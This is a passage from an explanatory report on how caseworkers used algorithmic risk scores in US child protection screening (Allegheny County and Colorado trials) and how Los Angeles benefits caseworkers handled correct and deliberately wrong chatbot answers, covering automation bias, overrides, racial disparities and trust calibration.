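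Staff also screened in 66% of all flagged referrals but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. This comparison is fragile because the later sample contains only 41 mistaken flags, so the nine-point difference amounts to about four decisions.

Fogliato and colleagues then compared referrals with the same correct score, controlling for the month, the type of allegation and the individual screener. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of staff screening in a referral were about 1.7 times as high as when it was correct. If staff had been following the displayed score, the odds should have been lower. When the displayed score was too high, the odds were about 1.2 times as high, which could mean that it slightly influenced some decisions.

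Families whose scores were too low were more likely to be screened in, and the way the fault worked may explain this. It removed facts from a family's history, so it probably lowered the scores of families with long histories, and these families seem to have been in more trouble than even their correct scores indicated. Once staff had screened them in, their odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened were about 2.8 times those of comparable families. Investigators had not seen the score, so these outcomes are a useful check on the screeners' decisions, although investigators could read the same records as the screeners.

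By contrast, referrals that were mistakenly flagged had about 2.4 times the odds of being screened in as similar referrals without a flag, and investigators were less likely to find that these families needed services. With so few cases, the researchers do not treat the difference in screen-ins as established (p = 0.02, against their threshold of 0.01). But the difference may be a sign of automation bias where screeners needed a supervisor's approval to override the tool.

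### Correcting a score or ignoring it

Screeners could have made these decisions by noticing that the score was wrong or by ignoring it, since both would produce much the same pattern. The researchers' term, "corrective overrides", suggests the first, in which a screener sees a 12, realises it is too low and departs from it. In the invented case, a screener who ignored the score would read about the earlier referrals and the jail record and screen in the report whatever the tool displayed.

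Screeners do not seem to have ignored the tool altogether. Among referrals whose correct score called for a flag, the share they screened in rose from 65% before the launch to 77% after it. Among all others, it fell from 61% to 49%. The flag alone cannot explain the rise, because after the launch screeners screened in nearly the same share of the first group whether or not the flag appeared. Fogliato and colleagues note that most of these referrals still displayed fairly high scores. They also suggest that the tool may have led screeners to pay more attention to family history in the records.

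Staff screened in about 1,500 (77%) of the 1,958 referrals with a missing flag. If the tool had never existed, they would have screened in about 1,270 of them at the earlier rate of 65%. By this rough calculation, most of the missing flags made no difference to the decision, because staff could reach it without the tool.

Screeners' ability to judge a call without the score depended on how the county had arranged the work. They heard the caller's account, which the tool did not use, and had the correct records in ClientView and time to open them. Many had learned the job before there was a score. The tool displayed its score without reasons, which De-Arteaga and colleagues think could have helped or hurt. A list of the inputs might have exposed the incorrect zeros, but screeners might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

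Screeners made good decisions on individual referrals without knowing about the fault, even though more than half of the scores they saw were too low. A screener who thinks the tool's scores are often wrong has little reason to suspect a broken query when she disagrees with another one. To find such a fault from overrides, someone would have to collect them and look for a pattern, such as frequent disagreement about families with long histories.

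### Newer staff and the score

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people who joined after the launch would cope as well with wrong scores. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, examined about 28,700 referrals that 76 screeners handled between December 2016 and December 2019. They classed 11 screeners as senior, with at least 300 referrals before the launch and at least 300 after it; 16 as junior, with at least 300 referrals, all after the launch; and the other 49 as temporary.

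Less experienced staff made decisions that matched the score more closely. Senior screeners were also more likely than the others to screen in a referral with the same score, even after the researchers controlled for the allegations, the family's characteristics, the month and the supervisor. The groups saw similar scores on average, 13.3 for senior staff and 13.0 for the others. However, some supervisors said they gave experienced screeners more complex cases, and the score may not capture that complexity.

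Newer staff may have trusted the tool more, but the study measured only how their decisions related to the score. Their training could also explain the result. Senior screeners had learned to piece together a family's history from raw records, while newcomers had learned the job with a score on the screen. The right remedy depends on the explanation. More practice with the records might help screeners who cannot read them well, but it would do less for those who can read them and see no need to because they trust the score.

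Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that senior screeners compensated for the fault better than newcomers did. This counts against the most worrying possibility, that the office was losing expertise, because wrong scores should have misled newcomers more if they couldn't judge a family without the score. However, the groups were small, and the data on wrong scores end in July 2018, when newcomers had been there for less than two years and could still ask experienced colleagues for advice. The result may not hold once those colleagues have left.

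Screeners who stay closer to the score do not necessarily make worse decisions. The researchers had no good measure of maltreatment, so they could not tell whether senior staff were protecting more children or investigating more families needlessly. The county could learn more by training some newcomers without the score for their first few months, then comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who had it from the start. It could also ask both groups how much they trusted the tool.

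### Racial disparity with and without the workers

Cheng and colleagues, a separate team, asked what would have happened if the county had relied on the tool alone. They assumed the county would have screened in every referral with a score of 15 or more, the range labelled high risk on screen.

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
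| The tool alone, August 2016 to May 2018 | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20 |
| Workers with the tool, same period | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Workers before the tool, January 2015 to July 2016 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11 |

Workers departed from the tool in both directions. They screened out 22.3% of all Black children and 17.6% of all white children against the tool's recommendation. They also screened in 13.1% of Black children and 19.5% of white children whom the tool would have screened out. (The article's text gives the last figure as 29.5%, which does not fit its own totals.)

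The comparison overstates how much workers narrowed the racial gap by overriding the scores they saw. It uses the corrected scores, but for most of the period many workers saw wrong ones. Fogliato and colleagues did a similar calculation with the displayed scores and found that the tool alone would have screened in 66% of referrals involving a Black child and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 points. Staff screened in 62% and 53%, which reduced the gap by about 6 points instead of 11.

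The size of the gap also depends on the threshold. A cut-off of 15 gives the second-largest gap of any between 10 and 20, though workers' decisions were less disparate at every cut-off in that range. The county says it never lets the tool decide alone, so the comparison is mainly relevant to critics' fear that it might one day do so.

A smaller gap may not be a better result. If poverty puts more Black children in the county at risk, equal rates would leave some of them without help. If neighbours and teachers report Black families too readily, even a gap of 9 points may be too large. On the county's own measures, the tool alone would have been right in 51.0% of cases, compared with 46.5% for workers. But those measures are later referrals and removals from home, and a decision to investigate can affect the chance of either.

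Studies disagree on whether introducing the tool narrowed the gap. Fogliato and colleagues found no effect. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2022) found that the tool reduced disparities in investigations among the referrals with the highest scores, and in later decisions to open a case. Vaithianathan works at the Auckland university whose team the county chose for the project. The county gave the tool to all its screeners at once, so researchers must rely on comparisons over time, whereas *Better Together?* (2025) used a randomised trial in Colorado.

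### Why workers departed from the score

To find out how workers had reduced the gap, Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021. One screener they watched considered a report alleging that a mother of four was using drugs. The screener thought the score of 11 was low, but she recommended an investigation because the drug allegation came on top of dental problems, earlier truancy and the presence of young children. One or two of these alone would not have been enough.

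In another case, the score was 20, the highest possible. The family had many earlier referrals and had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times. The screener wanted to screen the report out because the child was already in custody and investigating the home would achieve little.

Workers also objected to what the tool predicted. They wanted to know whether there was food in the fridge or whether a parent was drunk, but the score estimated the chance of foster care within two years. Several pointed out that a second referral might be about something different, or come from a former partner seeking revenge. A screener can therefore believe the score is accurate and still have good reason to override it, so an override is poor evidence of distrust.

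Most of the interviewees who discussed race said they did not base decisions on it, but five screeners said they took into account racial bias in who gets reported. The interviews offer plausible reasons for the smaller gap but cannot confirm them. They took place at least three years after the decisions in the data, and the researchers showed the workers the disparity figures before asking for their thoughts.

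### Distrust and home-made theories

Screeners did not know what data the tool used or how it weighted them, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' summary of interviews by Kawakami and colleagues. Some reran it with slightly different details to see how the score changed, and one asked a researcher to explain it. Some felt pressure to follow the recommendation or did not want the extra work of disagreeing with it. They also felt that the county discounted their feedback. This and their poor understanding of the tool undermined their trust.

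The screeners' theories about the tool were partly right. Nine of the people Cheng and colleagues interviewed thought it scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services and too low if they had little. The second half is plausible because the tool uses only public records, and a family that pays for private therapy leaves fewer of them. But one screener believed being on welfare raised a family's score. The county had stopped using public assistance as an input in November 2018, and it says that even before then, 45% of families receiving benefits scored lower than similar families not receiving them. A supervisor replied that families on welfare might still score higher because of other records, such as those on mental health.

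A theory like this can help a screener decide how much to trust a score, but it can also lead her to discount a high score that is right. The county could test the theory by comparing how accurate the scores are for families with long and short records, then share the result with screeners.

### The tool since the fault

The county was still using the tool in April 2024, when it published its review. The tool no longer predicts further referrals, partly because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The county sees the study of wrong scores as evidence that its staff find the tool helpful without relying on it too much. It also considers many of the public's concerns unjustified.

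The county has also changed what screeners see. If the score is 18 or more and there is a child under 16 in the household, the screen shows a "high-risk protocol" label instead of a number, and the software selects a screen-in by default. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the screen shows a "low-risk protocol" label and the software selects a screen-out. Supervisors can override both defaults, and the county says they regularly do.

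The low-risk default did not exist when De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff coped well with scores that were too low. In the invented case, the screener saw a score of 12 and could recommend an investigation of the hungry boy's home. If the same fault happened now and the boy was seven or older with no younger siblings, the software would select a screen-out, and a supervisor would have to override it. The only comparable evidence from the period of the fault concerns mistaken mandatory flags, and staff seemed more inclined to go along with the tool in those cases.

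## Colorado child protection teams with and without a risk score

A large county in Colorado introduced a tool similar to Allegheny's through a randomised trial, which Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills report in *Better Together?*. Teams could see the score for some families but not for others, a comparison that Allegheny's launch did not allow. The trial shows whether children came to less harm when teams could see the score, but not how often teams caught wrong scores, because nobody knew which scores were wrong.

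### How the trial worked

The county sends most reports of suspected abuse or neglect to a team that meets the next weekday morning. Each team has about five social workers, including at least one supervisor, drawn from a pool of about 170. One member looks up records while another types notes into a shared document. They talk until everyone agrees whether to screen the report in or out. During the trial, the teams screened in about 30% of these reports.

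Like Allegheny's tool, the Colorado tool gave a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. Most of the tool's predictive power came from the family's earlier contact with child protection, which the workers could look up themselves. The tool did not use the new allegation.

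Before the trial, workers learned about this gap through examples. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and therefore probably has a low score. A family with a long history may score high, but the team should not investigate if the new report describes nothing the law counts as abuse or neglect.

The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals. The first time a household appeared, a computer randomly assigned it to have its children's scores shown or hidden, and the household kept that assignment if someone reported it again. After one team member read the allegation aloud, another, usually the supervisor, looked up the case in the tool. Managers encouraged teams to look but did not require it, and nobody faced consequences for ignoring the tool. Teams wrote down the score in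 73% of the cases where they could see one, though they may have looked more often and forgotten to record it.

### Fewer injuries, within wide margins

Grimon and Mills measured outcomes with statewide hospital records, which neither the tool's developers nor the teams had used. Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. The p-value is 0.068, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%.

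The researchers' preferred measure combines six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries, exposure to drugs or alcohol, and emergency visits that proper care might have prevented. This harm index was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams had the risk score (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than those who did not. The researchers registered the six components in advance, but not the method of combining them. Several other methods give similar results, though a simple count of the distinct visits gives a p-value of 0.100.

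The share of children with extreme levels of harm, the top 1% on the index, fell by 60%, but that amounts to roughly 20 children, and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. They found no detectable effect on new reports, removals to foster care, or the rare admissions that doctors had explicitly coded as maltreatment.

In 11% of the cases where teams were assigned to see the risk score, workers tried to view it but a temporary fault prevented them. The children in these cases did no better than children whose teams were not supposed to see the score. This makes it less likely that the benefit came simply from consulting a tool, but the comparison is too small to rule this out.

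### Uncertain effects on Black, Hispanic and low-income children

Without the score, Black, Hispanic and low-income children and girls all had higher average harm than other children. The gaps appeared to narrow considerably when teams had the score:

| Group, compared with all other children | Children in the sample | Estimated change in the harm gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 170 | −62% | 0.546 |
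| Hispanic | 816 | −82% | 0.164 |
| Girls | 2,452 | −80% | 0.101 |
| Families receiving food stamps | 2,977 | −55% | 0.172 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported that the four together were highly significant, but Grimon and Mills withdrew that result after tracing it to an error in how their software handled the calculation. They now argue that a policymaker who began with no opinion could conclude that the gaps probably did not widen for Hispanic children, girls or low-income children. By a rough calculation on the same basis, there is about a one in twelve chance that the gap widened for Hispanic or low-income children, and more than a one in four chance that it widened for Black children.

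The score may also have changed whom teams investigated. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the score were 43 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child. (The article's text gives this figure as 60, which does not match its table.) With the score, the difference almost disappeared. But some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 Black children, and the preregistered analysis found a smaller change that was not statistically significant. Across all scores, the gap was 20 points without the score and an estimated 13 points smaller with it, but this change was not significant either.

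Teams that did not see the score investigated Hispanic and low-income children at about the same rate as other children with similar scores, so there was little disparity for the score to reduce in these groups.

### Better choices without following the score

At each score, teams screened in almost the same share of children whether or not they could see the score, and the total number of investigations did not change. If teams had deferred to the tool, they would have investigated more of the children with high scores.

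Teams with the score nevertheless seem to have chosen better which children to visit. Suppose two groups of 100 children each include 10 who will end up in hospital unless somebody visits, and teams visit 30 children in each group. If seven unvisited children end up in hospital in the first group and five in the second, the second group's teams chose better, whatever the scores were. Grimon and Mills applied this reasoning to the trial and found that, among children whom teams screened out, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the teams had the score, though this difference was significant only at the 10% level. When teams had the score, investigators, who did not normally see it, also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when teams worked without it.

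The teams' notes suggest how this happened. When the score was available, teams were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". A high score may have prompted team members to ask what had changed since the last visit. The reduction in harm was concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more attention for the allegation. They cannot rule out that seeing any number, high or low, had a similar effect by reminding teams that the history mattered.

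An agency that tracked only how often decisions matched scores would have concluded that the tool made no difference. When staff use a score as a prompt to look more closely, its influence will show up mainly in which cases they pick among those with the same score.

### What the algorithm might have done alone

The trial compared teams with and without the score, but it had no group in which the algorithm decided alone. Letting it do so would have been illegal, because workers must investigate some allegations however low the score, and they need evidence other than the score before investigating any family. The tool also made only a prediction and did not recommend investigating.

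Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened. They took the children whose teams had no score, sorted them by the score the tool would have shown, and supposed that the algorithm would investigate the top 30%, matching the teams' own rate. Every child then fell into one of four groups:

| Team without the score | Algorithm alone | Assumed harm to the child under the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
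| Investigates | Investigates | The harm in the hospital records |
| Does not investigate | Does not investigate | The harm in the hospital records |
| Investigates | Does not investigate | The same harm, as if the visit had made no difference |
| Does not investigate | Investigates | The recorded harm minus an assumed benefit, but never less than having no relevant hospital visits |

In the third row, the researchers favored the algorithm by assuming that no child suffers because it cancels a visit. For the fourth row, nobody knows how much a visit would have helped, so they tried a range of benefits, each time assuming the same benefit for every child. If a child's harm was 0.8 standard deviations above the lowest possible level, an assumed benefit of 0.5 meant that the algorithm's decision would reduce it to 0.3. With a benefit of 1, the harm would fall only to the lowest level.

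Real teams with the score did better than this favourable version of the algorithm for any benefit below one standard deviation. A benefit of one standard deviation would be very large, about twice the difference between children who entered foster care and those who did not. However, the difference between the teams and the algorithm was not statistically significant. The paper's claim that people with the tool "would outperform" automation is a reasonable reading of the estimates, but the trial has not established it.

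Comparing who would have been investigated requires fewer assumptions because it does not depend on the effects of a visit. Relying on the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams investigated without it.

The algorithm in this comparison also could not use the allegation in the report. An automated system that used it, or that applied the legal rules first and used the score only where they left a choice, might have done better. The estimate supports keeping people in charge of this tool, but it does not extend to prediction tools in general.

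The researchers also asked whether the county should require investigations at the highest scores. When teams could not see the score, the children who scored 20 and whom teams did not investigate later had harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a required investigation might have helped many of them. When teams could see the score, the figure was only 0.1 (p = 0.070 for the change). These teams were apparently already finding most of the children whom such a rule would catch.

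### What teams said about the scores

The trial notes are short and uneven. A fuller record comes from Douglas County, also in Colorado, which filmed its team meetings soon after it introduced an earlier tool of the same kind. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings, covering 207 referrals, in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* The county had randomly assigned which teams could see the score.

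Teams spent about 12 minutes on a referral. They went through the family's history, read the new report and discussed what to do. Teams with access to the score looked at it only after this discussion, and they were supposed to consider it before making a final decision.

When the score matched a team's view, the team moved on. One team member said a low score after a decision to screen out "makes sense". Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned such a score.

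Scores in the middle of the range frustrated the workers. They had to decide whether to investigate, and a middling score did not support either choice. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant, and another described such scores as useless. The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score who entered foster care, which could have helped them interpret a 12, but they discussed only the score.

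The teams paid most attention to very high or very low scores, and talked longest when they disagreed with the score. They usually attributed the disagreement to the tool's limits. They said it relied too much on old records, so it gave low scores to families without a history and high scores to families whose problems were in the past. They also suspected that it gave too much weight to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, and they knew it lacked context. In one case, a team thought a score was too high because it counted old allegations against a parent the child did not stay with overnight.

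Many of these objections were sound. The score did not take into account what was in the new report. One team screened out a family with a score of 19 because child protection had already investigated the earlier problems, which is a good reason not to investigate them again. But the tool has the same limits when its score matches the team's judgment, and nobody mentioned them in those cases. If a team wrongly decides that a family is safe and an incomplete record produces a low score, the score reassures the team that it was right. The Dutch police officers who preferred recommendations that fitted their own judgment showed a similar tendency.

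Workers also misunderstood the tool, expecting a parent's criminal record to raise the score when the tool did not use criminal records. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted they had not read the materials. A team that dismissed a high score because of a parent's old arrests would be correcting for something that was not part of the score.

### Two changed decisions and no revolt

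Eiermann and colleagues found only two referrals where a high score changed the team's decision. In one, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse because important facts were missing. After seeing a score of 16, one worker argued that the team should take its doubts about the child's cuts more seriously. In the other, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A score of 20 made one worker uncomfortable, and the team alerted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a joint investigation.

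Both scores led to more intervention, and no team cancelled an investigation because of a low score. In the county's wider trial of the tool, access to the score likewise made teams slightly more likely to investigate high-risk families but no less cautious about low-risk ones. When staff respond this way, a score that is too low is less likely to leave a child unprotected, though one that is too high may cause a needless visit.

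A regression also showed no association between the scores and the decisions (p = 0.72). The researchers take this as confirmation that scores seldom made teams reconsider, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest. The estimate is so imprecise that the odds of an investigation could be about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. The trial in the other Colorado county also shows that a score can improve decisions without any such association. The two changed decisions are better evidence of how little the score mattered, because they were identified from what people said.

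The teams consulted the tool as instructed and made a game of guessing what it would show. They did not oppose it on principle or seem to regard it as a threat to their authority. They treated it like the opinion of a colleague who had read only part of the file. This resembles calibrated trust in one respect, since they relied on the tool less where they knew it lacked information. The transcripts do not record what later happened to the children, so we cannot tell from them whether the teams' trust matched the tool's accuracy.

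The recordings come from the first months of use, when workers knew that researchers were watching. As the workers got used to the tool, they might have deferred to it more or stopped looking at it.

### A larger county where the effect faded

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, followed a large county in the western United States for almost two years after it introduced a risk score in December 2021. Vaithianathan led the development of the tool used in the randomised trial. In this county too, small teams met to discuss reports, each made up of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers. Because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score if they met in the morning but not in the afternoon.

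Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that access to the score had modest effects. Teams became less likely to investigate low-risk families, and more likely to choose an informal assessment over a formal investigation when they did act. They did not investigate more high-risk families. The effects appeared mainly in the first months, even though teams seemed to consult the tool more often over time.

If reliance had grown with experience, the effects should have become stronger. The researchers suggest that staff may have learned to rank families as the tool does without looking at it, or may have kept opening it but ignored it. The tool may also have become less accurate after the pandemic. In any of these cases, counting how often staff opened the tool would have suggested that reliance was growing.

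The study provides much weaker evidence than a randomised trial. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, although the average scores were about the same. The teams with the score therefore appeared to investigate more families. Different kinds of report came in at different times of day, so the gap may have existed before the launch, but the researchers couldn't check because the timestamps were unreliable. When they tried to adjust for the supervisor, the date and the type of report, their estimate of the reduction for low-risk families shrank from about 14 percentage points to about 9.

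The screen showed a colour as well as a score. Comparing families just above and just below a boundary between colours avoids some of these problems, because the two groups should be very similar. Teams were more likely to investigate families just above the boundary between orange (high risk) and red (very high risk) than those just below it. Most other boundaries made no difference. As in Douglas County, people seem to have noticed the extremes, though here they may have been reacting partly to the colour.

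### Why the teams could disagree

Like Allegheny's screeners, the teams in all three counties had the caller's account, which the tool lacked, so they had both a reason to form their own judgment and information to base it on. Grimon and Mills report that the agency deliberately limited the tool's information, partly to remind workers that their own diligence mattered. They suggest that giving a tool more data does not always help when a person makes the final decision, because the person may have less to contribute.

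The argument has limits in a benefit office. In the cleaner's case, hiding the payslips from the software would preserve the official's role but cause errors the software could have avoided. It makes more sense to give the official information that is hard to put into a database, such as a conversation with the claimant.

Teams in the randomised trial were also free to disagree with the score without justifying their decision, unlike Polish employment officers. Douglas County's teams had almost the same freedom, but one worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision "because of the score". Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could investigate high-risk families by default unless the team explains why not. This rule would prevent teams from ignoring the tool without explanation, but it would also make disagreeing harder, as having to justify decisions did in Poland.

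Discussion probably also helped. In a team, somebody has to read the report aloud, and members can voice doubts before the decision is final. Both changes of decision in Douglas County began with one uneasy worker. Haim and Vaithianathan think that group meetings reduce the danger of automation bias, but they did not test this. Discussion can also make a group complacent, as it may have done in Douglas County when teams welcomed scores that agreed with them.

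The evidence on group size is limited. Grimon and Mills found no clear difference in the score's overall benefit between larger and smaller teams, though larger teams seemed to do more to narrow some gaps between groups of children. The county did not assign workers to teams at random, and every team had several members, so the trial cannot show how one person working alone would have used the score.

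The timing of the score may also have mattered. Teams in the trial saw it before their discussion, and it seems to have changed what they talked about. Teams in Douglas County saw it after they had reached a view, which protected their independent judgment but gave the score less chance to influence them. The counties differed in too many other ways to attribute the contrast to timing.

An agency could test these conditions separately, without putting any child at risk, by using closed cases whose outcomes it knows. It could give the same files to individuals and to teams, show the score to some before they discuss the case and to others afterwards, and include a few scores it knows are wrong. It could then count how many of the wrong scores participants caught under each arrangement.

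## Los Angeles caseworkers given correct and incorrect chatbot answers

A later experiment with caseworkers in Los Angeles used a chatbot based on a large language model, which writes replies to questions instead of calculating scores. The researchers knew the right answer to every question and chose when the chatbot would give a wrong one, whereas nobody knew which scores in the Colorado trial were wrong.

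Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, recruited caseworkers from nonprofit organisations that help people claim benefits, and tested them on the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. Government officials decide SNAP applications. The caseworkers explain the rules, help clients work out whether to apply, and may help them fill in the form. Many deal with a dozen or more benefit programmes, so they can rarely become experts in any one. A chatbot is therefore useful to them, but its mistakes are also harder for them to spot.

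### A test with known answers

The researchers started with federal data on mistakes that SNAP agencies made between 2017 and 2022, such as ignoring income that a client had reported. They had the language model GPT-4 draft multiple-choice questions about similar situations. Experts who had audited SNAP cases in two states then revised the questions, and at least two of them confirmed each answer. The final set had 770 difficult questions about California's version of the programme, each with four or five options and one correct answer.

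Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers with an average of four years' experience each answered 45 questions online. The researchers drew these from 89 of the 770 questions and asked participants not to use Google, chatbots or other help. They randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion with every question.

The researchers had prepared all the suggestions in advance, though the text appeared gradually on the screen as if a chatbot were typing it. They had put each question to two language models many times. With the SNAP experts, they then picked the most helpful correct reply and, where the models had produced one, the most plausible incorrect reply. This let them set each participant's chatbot to one of ten levels of accuracy, from 53% (21 wrong suggestions out of 45) to 100%.

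### Better answers, but few errors caught

| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Average share of questions they answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Random guessing would have answered 20–25% of the questions correctly. The most accurate chatbot suggestions raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points, only slightly more than moderately accurate suggestions did. Caseworkers who saw the most accurate suggestions still answered about 11 of the 45 questions incorrectly, although they would have made at most two mistakes by copying every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this gap the "AI underreliance plateau".

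Carelessness does not seem to explain the gap. The test included an instruction midway through to pick a particular answer, which 37% of participants failed to follow. But those who followed it also got only 77% of the questions right with the best suggestions.

The researchers measured the effect of wrong suggestions by comparing answers to the 35 questions for which they had used them. They rated each question easy, medium or hard based on how well caseworkers without suggestions did on it.

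| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| 11 medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| 20 hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

The catch rate in the last column shows that caseworkers corrected fewer than one in five wrong suggestions. Many would have answered these questions incorrectly anyway, since caseworkers working alone got only 38% of them right. The wrong suggestions therefore lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

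The result for easy questions is more troubling. Three quarters of caseworkers answered correctly when they worked alone, but only about 30% did when the chatbot gave an incorrect answer. Gosciak and colleagues describe this as a fall of about two-thirds, although the figures in the table show a fall of 60%. The result is based on only four questions. It looks like automation bias, with caseworkers disregarding their own knowledge when it contradicted the chatbot.

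Participants in the Dutch teacher survey, who rarely followed the score, could see the conflicting evaluation on the screen, whereas caseworkers who doubted the chatbot had only their memory of the rules to check it against. The Los Angeles experiment also had no group that received the same suggestions from a human expert, so it cannot show whether caseworkers deferred to the chatbot because it was a machine or would have deferred to a confident colleague just as often.

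### How accurate a chatbot has to be

The figures for the 35 questions give a rough idea of when a chatbot does more good than harm. If it is right on a share *a* of the easy questions, caseworkers can expect to answer this percentage correctly:

85.4 × *a* + 29.7 × (1 − *a*)

This exceeds the 75% they achieve alone only if *a* is above about 81%. The same calculation gives a threshold of 56% for medium questions and 17% for hard ones. A chatbot that was right 70% of the time on every type of question would therefore improve caseworkers' answers to hard questions but worsen their answers to easy ones.

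The calculation assumes that caseworkers respond to a wrong suggestion the same way regardless of the chatbot's overall accuracy. The experiment supports this, because overall accuracy made almost no difference once the researchers accounted for whether each suggestion was right. In practice, chatbots are probably right more often on easy questions, which would reduce the harm.

Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot for the questions that matter most to clients, such as eligibility. This makes sense if staff already know the answer. But on the hard questions, caseworkers working alone did about as well as random guessing, so banning the chatbot would protect clients only if staff looked up the rule instead.

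### Two mistakes on one question

One test question concerned a client who wanted to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A deduction reduces the income that counts towards SNAP, so it can increase the benefit. The deduction is valid if the client is 60 or over and receives Social Security or disability payments, but not if the client is under 60 and not legally disabled.

In a hypothetical case, a caseworker who mostly helps older people remembers that medical travel counts as a medical expense. Her client is 67 and receives Social Security, but the chatbot wrongly answers that travel doesn't count. This sounds like a detail she might have missed, so she follows the suggestion and the client loses the deduction.

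Her second client is 40 and has no disability. The chatbot correctly replies that he cannot deduct medical costs. That answer contradicts what she has been telling clients for years, so she rejects it and wrongly tells him he can.

The caseworker has followed the incorrect suggestion and rejected the correct one, so both her answers are wrong. If she had done the opposite, both would have been right. Her rate of agreement with the chatbot would be 50% in either case.

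Each participant saw only one version of this question, so no one went through exactly this sequence. But both mistakes were common on the four questions whose answers depended on the client's circumstances. Caseworkers answered 33% of these correctly without a suggestion and 68% with a correct one, so they went against good advice nearly a third of the time. With a wrong suggestion, they answered only 7% correctly. The 7% is imprecise, because at most 37 people could have seen a wrong suggestion on any one of these questions.

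### What a satisfaction survey would miss

Of the 94 caseworkers who saw suggestions, 71 called them very or extremely helpful. Nobody chose "not at all helpful", not even the eight people whose chatbot was wrong on 21 of the 45 questions. An agency that relied only on these ratings might have bought the worst version of the chatbot.

Caseworkers said they had used about 70% of the suggestions. That would be too much reliance on a chatbot that was right half the time and too little on one that was always right, so asking staff how often they follow the advice would not reveal whether they rely on it appropriately. The researchers assigned the chatbot's accuracy at random and found no significant difference in how often caseworkers followed more and less accurate advice. The rate of agreement also changed little during the test. The more often a caseworker had agreed with earlier suggestions,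 the more likely she was to accept the next one. Gosciak and colleagues conclude that agreement depended mainly on a person's general tendency to agree and much less on whether the suggestion was right.

The researchers also measured trust more directly by asking participants what share of the suggestions had been correct. The average estimate was 76%, while the true average, weighted by the number of people at each accuracy level, was about 86%. Caseworkers therefore trusted the chatbot too little on average. But their estimates had almost no relation to the accuracy of the suggestions they had seen (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match), so they must typically have greatly overestimated the worst chatbot's accuracy and greatly underestimated the perfect one's.

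Despite this, caseworkers who thought more highly of the chatbot did better on the test. Among those given equally accurate suggestions, each additional percentage point in their estimate of the chatbot's accuracy was associated with 0.27 points more correct answers. The researchers think this is because even the worst chatbot was about as accurate as a caseworker working alone, so following it more often usually helped. Another possible explanation is that caseworkers who know the rules score higher and also rate the chatbot more highly, because they recognise more of its correct suggestions.

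Good experience with the chatbot did not noticeably raise trust in this test. But the test probably took only about half an hour, and Gosciak and colleagues don't mention telling participants which answers were right. An official who gets feedback on her cases for several years has more evidence for judging whether a system is reliable.

The experiment also did not measure how carefully people checked. Caseworkers spent about as long on a question with a suggestion (37 seconds) as on one without (38 seconds), but the suggestion gave them more to read, so they may have spent less time thinking about the rule. The suggestions cited no sources and participants were not supposed to look anything up, so the test measured whether they could recognise a bad answer unaided. About 63% of them used Google at least once a day at work, so they might catch more errors there if they were suspicious enough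 to search.

### Fourteen weeks with the real chatbot

The experiment grew out of a chatbot that caseworkers in Los Angeles County were already trying. Nava, which builds technology for government agencies, developed the chatbot. It launched the pilot with Imagine LA, a nonprofit that works to reduce poverty and homelessness, according to Route Fifty's *Los Angeles turns to AI to give public benefits enrollment a boost* (2025).

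Nava's *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot* describes how the chatbot searches official documents that Nava has selected and writes a short answer in plain language. Below the answer, it shows passages from the documents with links to the originals. The language model only indicates which paragraphs it used, and ordinary software copies the text, which makes an invented quotation much less likely. Nava also instructed the chatbot to say when the documents do not contain an answer.

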